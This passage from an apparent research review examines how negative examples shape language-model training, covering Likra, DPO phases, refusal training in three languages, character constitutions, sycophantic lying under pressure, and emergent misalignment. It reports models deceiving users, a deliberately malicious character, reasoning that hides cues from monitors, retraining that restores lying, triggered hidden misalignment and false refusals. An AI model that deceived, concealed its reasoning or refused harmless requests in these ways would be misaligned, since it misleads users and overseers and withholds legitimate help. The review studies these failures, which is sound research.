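Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, kept the two halves apart by training two copies of a model. The positive head learned correct answers to multiple-choice questions by ordinary SFT. The negative head learned incorrect answers in the same way, so it became more likely to give them. Their likelihood-ratio model, Likra, then scores each option by

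log π_pos(y | x) − log π_neg(y | x)

and picks the highest. An option loses points if the copy trained on mistakes finds it likely.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B started at 60.0%. SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and Likra, which added an equal number of incorrect answers, reached 81.2%. The improvement came suddenly, between about 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. When Hamdan and Yuret used the untrained model as the positive head, the learning curve was similar.

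A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible wrong answers. The most likely wrong option was fairly likely before SFT and remained so afterward. The negative head made wrong options more likely and correct ones less likely, though it was never trained on a correct answer.

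Likra improved most when trained on plausible wrong options from the same question, such as salt water when the question asks which substance is a compound and the answer is table salt. Answers to other science questions worked less well. Unrelated sentence endings from HellaSwag worked least well but still brought Likra to about 70%, which is more than SFT achieved. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the subtraction itself. Both heads give higher scores to common words and phrases, and taking the difference removes that shared preference.

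Likra can't easily generate text, so all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Likra also avoids the main difficulty of contrastive training, which is that lowering the probability of a wrong answer can lower the probability of the right one too, because it never lowers wrong answers in the model that has to produce the right one. The experiment shows that wrong answers contain a lot of usable information, but DPO may not extract it as well as Likra does.

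Cai and colleagues' results suggest that DPO has trouble with these near misses. Their student models had already learned from GPT-4o's solutions, so the students' failures were often close to correct, and those failures made the worst negatives. In another test, they generated eight candidates per prompt from one source and chose among them by the probability the student assigned them, matching the chosen failures on length and share of tests passed. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 63.1% when they chose unlikely failures and 61.9% when they chose likely ones. Unlikely failures also worked best with the other sources.

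Likelihood displacement could explain the difference from Likra, but Cai and colleagues tracked likelihoods during training and found that they didn't explain why smaller models made better negatives. Their result also fits poorly with the squeezing effect, which predicts that unlikely negatives do more damage. However, the squeezing effect describes single gradient steps, and how much it matters over a whole training run seems to depend on the data.

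### Early and late in training

A single test score at the end of training can't show when each half did its work. To find out, Wang and colleagues used endpoint probing, the same check they ran on NPO: whether a step at an earlier checkpoint makes the finished model's answers more likely. Here they ran it on each half of the loss separately. The score is

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where L_end is the SFT loss on the finished model's answers and L is the part of the loss under examination. A positive score means that a small step on L moves the model towards its eventual answers. Since gradients add, the score for DPO is the sum of a score for raising y+ and a score for lowering y−. Predictions from these scores matched the actual effect of single steps almost perfectly.

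Wang and colleagues trained two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, with DPO on UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, raising y+ accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and lowering y− had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, raising y+ initially moved the model towards its final answers and lowering y− moved it away, but both effects reversed later in training. In Qwen, the reversal came between steps 120 and 150.

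A half with a negative score can still be useful, because the final answers may not be the best possible ones. Wang and colleagues removed each half during the period when its score was negative, and win rates fell both times. They conclude that a half acts as a regulariser while its score is negative. The evidence is weaker for the later period, when they removed y+, because training on negatives alone can damage a model for other reasons.

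Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. Under PPO and GRPO, raising the better samples always moved the model towards its final answers and lowering the worse ones always moved it away, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues think the negative half keeps the model exploring alternatives here. A version of DPO that sampled fresh answers showed the same switch as ordinary DPO, so fresh sampling doesn't explain the difference. That result doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' proof that on-policy negatives cancel out, because a reward model had selected the worse of two samples as y−.

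Wang and colleagues used the switch to design controlled DPO (cDPO), which changes the weights of the two halves during training:

L_cDPO = 2(1 − λ) L⁺ + 2λ L⁻

The DPO loss has two halves: L⁺ raises the likelihood of the preferred answer y+, and L⁻ lowers that of the rejected answer y−. The weight on L⁻ is λ, and the weight on L⁺ is 1 − λ, so λ = ½ gives ordinary DPO. In cDPO, λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, between steps 100 and 200 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the model trains only on preferred answers at first and only on rejected ones at the end. On AlpacaEval, Qwen trained with DPO beat its SFT version in 72.1% of comparisons, and several alternative cDPO schedules raised this to between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, the win rate was 67.1% with DPO and 69.5% to 77.5% with the alternative schedules. These win rates aren't corrected for length, and the experiments didn't test refusals or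 honesty.

The switch may explain some of the disagreement over negatives. If y− shapes answers to unfamiliar prompts mainly late in training, its quality would look unimportant in a short run but might not in a longer run on the same pairs. Pan and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show whether the value of a good negative changes during training.

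## Effects on refusals, character and stated values

Most comparisons between chosen and rejected responses come from tests of helpfulness, mathematics or code. Fewer studies train models on pairs of good and bad behavior and then measure behavior. Three studies from 2026 used both SFT and DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests in Arabic, Hausa and Brazilian Portuguese.

### Refusals in Arabic

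Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tracked both false refusals and refusals of harmful prompts. They tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on AraSafe, a set of 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless human-written prompts. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Its labels matched human labels on 88.7% of a sample of 300.

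After ten updates of 32 examples each, SFT on refusals alone made Llama-3-8B and ALLaM-7B refuse at least 99.9% of the harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues then added harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, so that refusals made up 5% to 30% of the data. For each model, they selected the run with the fewest false refusals among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts.

They ran DPO on the selected models with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, y+ was a refusal and y− was a harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, y+ was a helpful answer, and y− was a lower-ranked helpful answer in version 1 and a refusal in version 2. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused. Both DPO columns come from runs that interleaved harmful and harmless pairs in the training file.

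| Model | Before training | Selected SFT | SFT, then DPO version 1 | SFT, then DPO version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

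SFT improved both rates for ALLaM and Fanar, while DPO didn't improve both for any model. DPO made the Qwen models refuse all kinds of prompts less often and Llama and Fanar refuse them more often, although all five models trained on the same pairs. The comparison favours SFT somewhat, because Zbib and colleagues searched over mixtures for SFT but not for DPO.

Version 2 penalised refusals of harmless prompts directly, but its false-refusal rates were within about a point of version 1's on three models and three points higher on Llama. One possible reason is that its harmless prompts came from a general collection of Arabic preference data. If the model was already unlikely to refuse those prompts, penalising refusals of them would have taught it little about the harmless prompts it did refuse.

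Individual DPO runs could also produce very poor results. Two version 1 runs on Llama, which differed only in the order of the training file, ended with false-refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%. The training program reshuffled the data by default, so the file order may not have caused the difference.

The study did not test general capability, and it measured refusals rather than harm. People examined 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and judged 25 of them harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused text or safe redirections.

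### A return to the starting point in Hausa

DPO seems at first to have done much better in Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and had people correct 3,000 of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the pairs, and had Gemini judge the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

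The scores in the table are percentages. Helpfulness is measured on the harmless prompts, with half credit for partial answers. Language quality is measured on the replies to harmful prompts, with half credit for a medium rating.

| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT and DPO, corrected data | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
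| SFT, all data | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

On the corrected data, adding DPO cut false refusals from 40.5% to 11.0%, and the judge rated every reply to a harmful prompt as safe. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns to refuse fluently from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

But the untrained model had a false-refusal rate of 9.6% and a perfect safety score too, because it could barely write Hausa. After DPO, the models were close to that starting point on every measure in the table. Their answers also looked similar. The untrained model and both DPO models switched to Chinese when asked about a Hausa millet dish. When asked how to steal candles from a particular shop, all three wrote muddled descriptions of the shop without refusing. The judge was instructed to count harmless information as safe, so a safety score of 100% doesn't mean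 the model always refused.

DPO may therefore have erased most of what SFT had taught, including the tendency to refuse too often. Both stages trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. The results would also look like this if the researchers had accidentally tested the DPO adapter without the SFT adapter. In either case, the fall in false refusals is poor evidence that the negatives taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

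The 7,000 uncorrected pairs helped SFT but made almost no difference to DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that both answers in those pairs were safe and differed only in quality, so comparing them taught the model little about safety. In SORRY-Bench training, pairs of two refusals had been harmful.

### A better margin with no refusals

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) shows that DPO can also meet its objective almost perfectly without changing what a model does. The paper describes three attempts to make a Brazilian model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. The first used preference pairs from an existing dataset, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from other groups. Neither attempt changed the model's compliance.

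The second attempt was on-policy, and each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had given. After 153 updates with β = 0.1, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. It still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests and continued to comply with prompts from its training data.

This wasn't likelihood displacement, because the implicit reward of the refusals had risen to 0.85. Dividing by β gives a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, which makes a refusal about 4,900 times as likely as before. The harmful answers had become about a sixth as likely. A refusal can become that much more likely and still almost never appear if it was unlikely enough to start with.

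Menezes and colleagues trace the failure to the first token. During training, the program computes the probability of each token in a fixed answer given the tokens before it. The margin therefore includes the later words of a refusal, such as "help with that" after "I can't". When the model writes its own answer, it reaches those words only if it begins a refusal.

Suppose the model starts its reply to a request for malware with "Sure" 99.9% of the time and with "Sorry" 0.01% of the time. DPO could make "Sorry" ten times as likely, which adds 2.3 to the refusal's log-probability, and gain another 6.2 from the words that follow. The margin would be large, but the model would still begin with "Sorry" only once in a thousand replies, and never if it always chose the most likely token.

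The explanation fits the numbers, but it is an inference from the margins and the finished answers. A direct test would track the probability of the first token during training. The practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation, since a developer can sample answers from the model instead of relying on the margin.

SFT did teach the model to refuse. After Menezes and colleagues trained it on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1–3%, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. SFT can't make up for an unlikely first token with gains on later tokens in the same way. A first token with a probability of 0.01% adds 9.2 to the loss, and that part falls only when the model becomes more likely to start a refusal.

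The model scored 2.54 out of 10 on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench before this training and 2.67 after it. On a Portuguese version of IFEval, the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. Its scores on three multiple-choice exams were close to chance both times, so they could not have fallen much even if the training had damaged the model. The study also doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms, because the on-policy DPO run was short and the two runs used different data.

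### Training a character

Refusal is a narrow behaviour, but developers also want a model to keep a consistent character, such as being candid or caring, on any topic. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open method for this and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, a loving one, a sycophantic one and a misaligned one that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice.

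A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers. It had the constitution in its system prompt, and the researchers started its private reasoning with a sentence about expressing its character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the negatives. The prompts came from LIMA, a small general-purpose dataset, and from a new set designed to bring out the traits in each constitution. The model in training never saw the constitution or the stronger model's reasoning, so it had to learn to show the character without them.

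The loss had three parts:

L = L_DPO + 0.1 · L_SFT(y+) + a KL penalty at each token

The SFT term helps to prevent displacement, and the KL penalty was there for stability.

These pairs resemble the ones that failed in *More is Less*, apparently because a student can distinguish a stronger model's answers from its own by style alone. That may matter less here because style is much of what character training is meant to change. The SFT term may also have helped, but Maiya and colleagues did not test the method without it.

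In a second stage, the DPO-trained model generated data about itself. It wrote 10,000 replies to ten requests for reflection, such as a diary entry about its beliefs, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. A Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training ended with one epoch of SFT on these texts, without negatives.

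Maiya and colleagues tested whether the models stayed in character when told to drop it, for example by a request to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. They compared the trained models with two alternatives: putting the constitution in the system prompt, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. Characters set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and adding the second training stage improved on DPO alone.

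Another test began each conversation with an ordinary reply from the original model, then prompted the trained model with "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, measured how well the character returned.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

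A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, compared pairs of answers from different methods for coherence. The fully trained models beat steering in 78% to 94% of comparisons and beat models trained with the DPO stage alone in 75% to 88%. They beat prompting easily on Llama and Qwen but in only 56.5% of comparisons on Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers, so it may have favoured models trained to write like it.

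Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models chose to show. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, then had the judge guess which it had chosen. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. Training made models favour the traits in their constitution and avoid opposite ones, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The negatives could have contributed to this, since they trained the student away from its ordinary manner. The models could also have generalised from the preferred answers.

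The study has no ablation that isolates the effect of the negative samples. Its only comparison between training methods is DPO alone against DPO plus SFT, and the further gains came from adding SFT. Measuring the effect of the negatives would require training a copy of the model on GLM's answers alone and comparing it with the DPO model.

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the characters on five capability benchmarks and concluded that training did not degrade capability, except in the misaligned character. The table shows two of the benchmarks.

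| Model | Test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

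The conclusion holds for most of the results, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with both benevolent characters, and each score had a standard error of only about one point. The misaligned character's losses may be deliberate, because its constitution included an instruction to give plausible but misleading information.

### Training on a user's stated values

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used negatives that another user might have preferred, whereas the studies of refusals and character used answers nobody wanted. They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, tradition and caring, and measured each person's priorities with a 57-item questionnaire.

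Poole and Jahanbakhsh used language models to write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, such as one from a person choosing between a six-month residency and neighbours who depend on their help. Each request came with two defensible answers, one for each side. To train for a given value, they took the cases in which only one answer strongly expressed it, and used that answer as y+ and the other as y−, which gave about 137 pairs per value. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each value with DPO. When a user asked for advice, they combined the adapters for the two relevant values that the user ranked highest.

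The first adapters, trained on the original short answers, failed because they wrote overly brief advice that ignored the conflict in the request. GPT-4o then expanded both answers in every pair into full advice, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh used these longer pairs for the final adapters.

A rater model scored how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the order of those scores with the user's own priorities, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Another model rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

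| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama: logic | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Prompt naming the selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| DPO adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

On Llama, the adapters worked about as well as a prompt, and combining them worked better than either alone. On Qwen, most of the improvement came from the prompt. The loss in logic may be smaller than the judge model's scores suggest. Human raters gave Llama's unpersonalised advice 4.10 and its advice with both the adapters and the prompt 3.88, a gap of 0.22, compared with 0.56 for the judge model.

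Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that values such as power and status were the hardest for the model to express, and suggest that these values conflict with its cautious, prosocial defaults. With adapters and prompt, the match was 0.41 for users who put dominance first and 0.61 for those who put the preservation of nature first. But the unpersonalised model had started at −0.04 and 0.24, so the match improved slightly more for the first group (by 0.45, compared with 0.37). The defaults seem to have lowered the starting match for that group without making the model harder to personalise.

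The study did not include an SFT comparison, so an adapter trained only on answers that express achievement might have done as well. It also didn't test general capability beyond the logic of the advice.

### What separated success from failure

Including harmless prompts in the training mix is the best-supported approach, but only for SFT. Refusal-only training ruined all five Arabic-capable models, while training on mixtures did not. Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed and varied the amount of general data. When the share of general data rose from 10% to 50%, false refusals fell from 11 of 34 harmless prompts to 2. At 60% they rose to 4, which could be chance. The model refused all 16 harmful prompts at shares up to 30%, and 14 or 15 of them at higher shares. For DPO, Zbib and colleagues compared two kinds of harmless pair and found little difference, but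 they did not test a version without harmless pairs.

The evidence about on-policy negatives is indirect. Training with them didn't make Manacá refuse, and the value adapters worked without them, using preferred and rejected answers from other models. Character training worked with the student's own answers as negatives, but Maiya and colleagues tried no other kind. These projects differed in almost everything else, so they can't show how much on-policy negatives help when the rest of the training stays the same.

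The failure of the short value pairs suggests that training answers should resemble the answers a developer wants in use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that longer answers improved results but give no figures, and the expansion added reasoning as well as length. They lengthened y+ and y− together, so their results don't show whether the two should match in length. This matters for refusals, which are usually much shorter than the harmful answers they replace, but none of these studies varied the difference in length.

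The influence of the starting model is also mostly an inference. Manacá complied with nearly every harmful request before DPO, while the Arabic-capable models already refused about 70% or more and then had SFT on refusals. DPO may be better at adjusting how often a model refuses than at introducing refusals it almost never writes. The Arabic results show that identical pairs can push different models in opposite directions, but they don't identify which property of the models is responsible. The earlier refusal rate alone doesn't explain the difference, because SFT had brought all five models to refusing between 90% and 93% of harmful prompts before DPO began.

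## Correcting against suppressing: tests on deception and harmful advice

Making a lie less likely and teaching a model the truth are different goals, but preference training usually pursues both at once. Two projects from 2026 help separate them. In one, researchers took models that lied under pressure, then penalised the lie in some runs and taught an honest answer in others. In the other, the researcher compared deleting harmful advice from a training set with correcting it.

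### Lies matched with honest answers

In an experiment from the work on a method called pressure-aware counterfactual targets (PACT), a model was asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, and it correctly answered Darwin. When the system prompt told it to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user suggested Sydney, the model told the user they were absolutely correct.

Each training example contains a neutral prompt x_n, the same question under pressure x_p, and the model's own answer to each. An example qualifies only if the neutral answer is correct and the pressured one asserts a falsehood, which excludes most cases where the model simply doesn't know the answer. The honest answer serves as y+ and the lie as y−. Most examples involve sycophancy. In a few, the model plays a role such as a public relations officer for a drug company with something to hide.

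The researchers compared four main ways of training on these tuples:

- NPO lowers the probability of the lie given x_p, while an SFT term keeps the honest answer likely given x_n.
- DPO prefers the honest answer to the lie, with both given x_p.
- Neutral-answer training is SFT on the honest answer and its reasoning given x_p, with the loss −log π(y+ | x_p). The model learns to respond as if there were no pressure.
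- PACT is also SFT, but its target reasoning opens with an acknowledgement. The model notes that the system prompt wants it to agree, that agreeing with a falsehood would be dishonest, and that it will work out the answer for itself. PACT also trains on a few hundred harmless prompts with system instructions, using the original model's replies as targets.

Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, were trained for 500 updates. The table gives results as percentages, on 120 held-out questions for R1 and 286 for QwQ. A judge model counted an answer as deceptive if the tested model asserted the user's false claim but did not assert it when asked neutrally. Accuracy is the share of answers that matched a reference.

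| Training | R1: deceptive | QwQ: deceptive | R1: accuracy under pressure | QwQ: accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 66.6 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| NPO | 25.0 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 5.5 | 36.7 | 42.3 |
| Neutral answer | 2.5 | 0.7 | 53.3 | 75.9 |
| PACT | 2.5 | 1.0 | 45.8 | 68.9 |

NPO left a quarter of R1's answers deceptive. It only appeared to work on QwQ, which answered 22.4% of the questions correctly under pressure, compared with 72.7% without it. The model often dropped the false statement but kept the flattery, telling users that their intuition was very close to the truth.

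NPO's poor result is partly due to its settings. With β = 0.1 and answers of about 500 tokens, the penalty fades once each token is roughly 15% less likely. It had almost vanished by step 50, so the model trained almost entirely on the SFT term for the other 450 steps. Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length makes the penalty last longer. At one such setting, QwQ's deception fell to 0.3% and its accuracy under pressure rose to 54.2%, but R1 produced fluent text that did not answer the questions.

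DPO removed most of the deception in both models, but it also lowered R1's MMLU score by 5.7 points and QwQ's accuracy on neutral questions by 6.7 points. Attempts to make DPO's training pressure last longer ruined both models.

Each row of the table comes from a single training seed. When the researchers repeated neutral-answer training with another seed and with shuffled data, deception ranged from 2.5% to 5.8% on R1 and from 0.7% to 1.4% on QwQ. The small differences between the last two rows therefore mean little.

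### Context blindness

Neutral-answer training barely changed GSM8K or MMLU scores, but it damaged the models in ways that those tests don't measure. The training target comes from a prompt without the pressure, so the model learns to reason as if there were no system prompt. It then ignores harmless system prompts too, which the researchers call context blindness.

They tested it with 30 prompts that asked the model to keep a secret from the user, such as a surprise party, and with 500 prompts that set a simple rule, such as using no commas. They also counted how often the model's reasoning under pressure mentioned the user. The first figure in each cell is for R1 and the second for QwQ.

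| Training | Secrets kept, of 30 | Rules followed (%) | Reasoning mentions user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 / 27 | 82.4 / 94.2 | 91.1 / 99.8 |
| NPO | 25 / 18 | 82.6 / 96.6 | 76 / 99.9 |
| Neutral answer | 2 / 2 | 54.8 / 74.8 | 14 / 34 |
| Neutral answer with acknowledgement | 6 / 9 | 48.0 / 84.2 | 99.4 / 99.9 |
| Neutral answer with harmless examples | 24 / 26 | 82.8 / 94.4 | 15 / 40 |
| PACT (both additions) | 25 / 28 | 81.4 / 93.6 | 97.8 / 99.4 |

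In PACT, adding the acknowledgement restores mentions of the user in the reasoning but few of the secrets. Adding the harmless examples restores the secrets and the rule-following, but the reasoning still doesn't mention the user.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two other models to answer prompts containing a misleading hint as they would without the hint. The models became less likely to mention the hint, even on questions where it still changed their answer. Such omissions matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

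DPO may also cause context blindness, since its preferred answer is the same neutral one. After DPO, R1's reasoning mentioned the user about 5% as often as before, and QwQ's about 43% as often. The researchers did not test DPO on secrets or system-prompt rules.

The target also needs to include the model's own reasoning. Models trained on reference answers without any reasoning learned to skip reasoning in general, and their GSM8K accuracy fell from about 94% to 76% for R1 and 37% for QwQ.

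PACT still made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion. On questions that R1 could not answer alone, its agreement with a user who was right fell from 81% to 25%, and QwQ's fell from 82% to 30%. Rejecting both good and bad suggestions may be reasonable when a model can't answer a question alone, because it then can't distinguish between them.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found the same pattern in smaller models. They compared four methods that train a model to answer alike with and without a hint, including one equivalent to neutral-answer training. On questions the model got wrong without a hint, hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints naming a wrong one. Changing the training targets according to whether the hint was right mostly weakened the training's effect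 on both kinds of hint. Three of the methods used no negative samples. The fourth used reinforcement learning to make hint-following answers less likely when the hint had made them more common, regardless of whether the hint was right.

### Adding the lie as a negative

PACT's developers also tested more directly what a negative sample adds. They kept the neutral answer as the target and added an NPO penalty on the lie, scaling the penalty by length so that it would not fade early.

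Deception did not fall any further overall. On R1 it was 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for the neutral answer alone (one lie fewer), and on QwQ it was 1.4%, compared with 0.7% (two more). The share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction dropped from 61.6% to 49.9% on R1 and from 77.4% to 69.5% on QwQ.

Some tuples lacked a usable lie, so the version with the penalty trained on a different mix of examples. As a control, the researchers also trained on neutral answers from that same mix. They did not report IFEval for this control, but its other results allow a fairer comparison. They also simulated someone retraining the finished model to lie, using ten lies about questions from neither the training nor the test data. The last two rows give the percentage of answers that an automatic check flagged as asserting the false claim.

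| Measure (R1 / QwQ) | Neutral answer | Neutral answer and penalty on the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Rules followed (%) | 64.2 / 89.4 | 48.6 / 86.4 |
| Secrets kept, of 30 | 5 / 20 | 0 / 2 |
| Flagged before retraining (%) | 8.7 / 2.2 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| Flagged after ten lies (%) | 82.5 / 75.8 | 7.8 / 2.9 |

Ten examples were enough to bring back the lying in a model trained only on neutral answers, but they had almost no effect on a model trained with the penalty. SFT on the honest answer lowers the lie's probability only indirectly, and a few updates can raise it again. The penalty probably lowers it so far that ten examples don't bring the lying back.

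The protection has limits. Training on 25 lies raised the flagged share to 49.5% on R1 and 19.0% on QwQ, and ten lies from the original training data overcame the protection when the learning rate was tripled. PACT alone lacked this protection, with 77.7% of R1's answers and 71.8% of QwQ's flagged after training on ten lies about new questions. The researchers did not combine the penalty with PACT's targets, so it isn't clear whether a model could have the protection without the loss of context.

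### Correcting harmful advice or deleting it

Models can also be trained to imitate harmful examples, and the effects may spread well beyond the subject of those examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original demonstration by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on code with security vulnerabilities and found that the models also began to behave badly on general prompts. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as educational. Researchers call the phenomenon emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that appears on prompts outside the training domain, has content from outside that domain, and reflects a genuine change in behaviour.

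Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting harmful training examples with keeping their prompts and replacing the answers. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. He chose some of the bad answers at random, then either deleted those examples or had another model rewrite the answers to be correct, at about the same length.

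Each model answered 56 open questions 20 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. Epifano measured the share of coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. That share was 28.5% with the data unchanged. The table gives averages over three training seeds.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
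| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting even half of the bad advice lowered misalignment by only 2.2 points. Rewriting 25% or 50% of it worked better than deleting the same share, but three seeds were too few to tell which worked better at 10%. Rewriting also led to better answers on held-out medical questions, scoring 12.9 points out of 100 higher than deletion at 25% and 26.1 points higher at 50%.

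Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers also beat deleting a quarter of them, by 5.1 points on a second base model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points when the Qwen model was trained on risky financial advice.

### What the correction has to contain

Epifano ran several controls to find out why rewriting helped. Paraphrasing a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their claims gave a misalignment rate of 29.6%, so new wording alone had no clear benefit. The dataset's own correct answers did about as well as the rewritten ones (25.1% against 24.8%).

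Part of rewriting's advantage over deletion comes from having more correct medical answers, even if they answer different questions. Replacing a quarter of the bad examples with an equal number of new, correctly answered questions lowered the rate to 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and rewriting. The gap between this result and rewriting was clear in the first three seeds but uncertain in three more.

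Epifano also tried replacement answers on unrelated subjects such as bicycles and pets. Telling the rewriter to act as a careful assistant that avoids harm lowered misalignment by 0.85 points compared with a neutral instruction, a difference within the margin he had set for treating the two instructions as equivalent.

Deception, the fault that training targeted, was likewise about as rare without PACT's acknowledgement as with it. The acknowledgement's benefit appeared in the model's reasoning, which Epifano's tests did not examine. The wording of a correction can evidently matter for side effects even when it barely changes the main measure.

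### Repairing a model after training

In a separate experiment, Epifano trained the misaligned medical models for another 107 steps. Training on corrected answers to the original prompts reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked almost as well, reducing it to 2.5%, while generic chat data with answers of similar length reduced it only to 14.9%.

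Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report an even broader effect in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They misaligned models on one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring, and then trained them on good answers from another. With most combinations, this second round of training brought misalignment close to zero.

However, a quick repair can seem more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a model, which then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Epifano's design controls for answer length, so this problem probably doesn't explain his results.

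A more serious possibility is that the misalignment was still there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on good answers afterwards, can stop a model from behaving badly on standard tests while it still does so when prompts contain certain triggers. Epifano did not test for such triggers and acknowledges that they could affect his deletion, rewriting and repair results.

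### When SFT on the right answers failed

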